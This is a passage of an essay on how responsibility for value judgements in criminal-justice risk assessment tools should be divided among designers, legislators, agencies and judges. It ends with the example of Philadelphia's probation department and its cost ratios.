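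Designers have the weakest claim to make these value judgements, but they can't avoid making some of them. Douglas argues that scientists have the same responsibility as anyone else for the foreseeable consequences of their mistakes, especially since people tend to treat what they say as authoritative. A company that sells a tool that labels risk "low", "medium" or "high" can foresee that officials will treat the labels as advice. MacGillivray answers that binding rules often determine an analyst's choices, and that responsibility then lies with the institutions that write the rules. American risk assessment has few such rules, so a vendor's default setting often becomes policy because nobody replaces it.

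These claims are compatible if each group makes the part of the judgement it is best placed to make. Legislators could set the range of cost ratios for each consequence, and an agency could choose and publish a cut-off within that range. Designers would report probabilities, state which outcome and loss function they used, and show how many errors of each kind to expect at several cut-offs. A judge could still depart from the result for a reason specific to the defendant, but would have to state it.

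Philadelphia came closest to this arrangement, but the probation department's leaders later lowered their stated ratio because they lacked staff. If a legislature set a ratio without funding the supervision it implied, its agencies would face the same shortage and would probably go back to setting the cut-off to fit their budgets.
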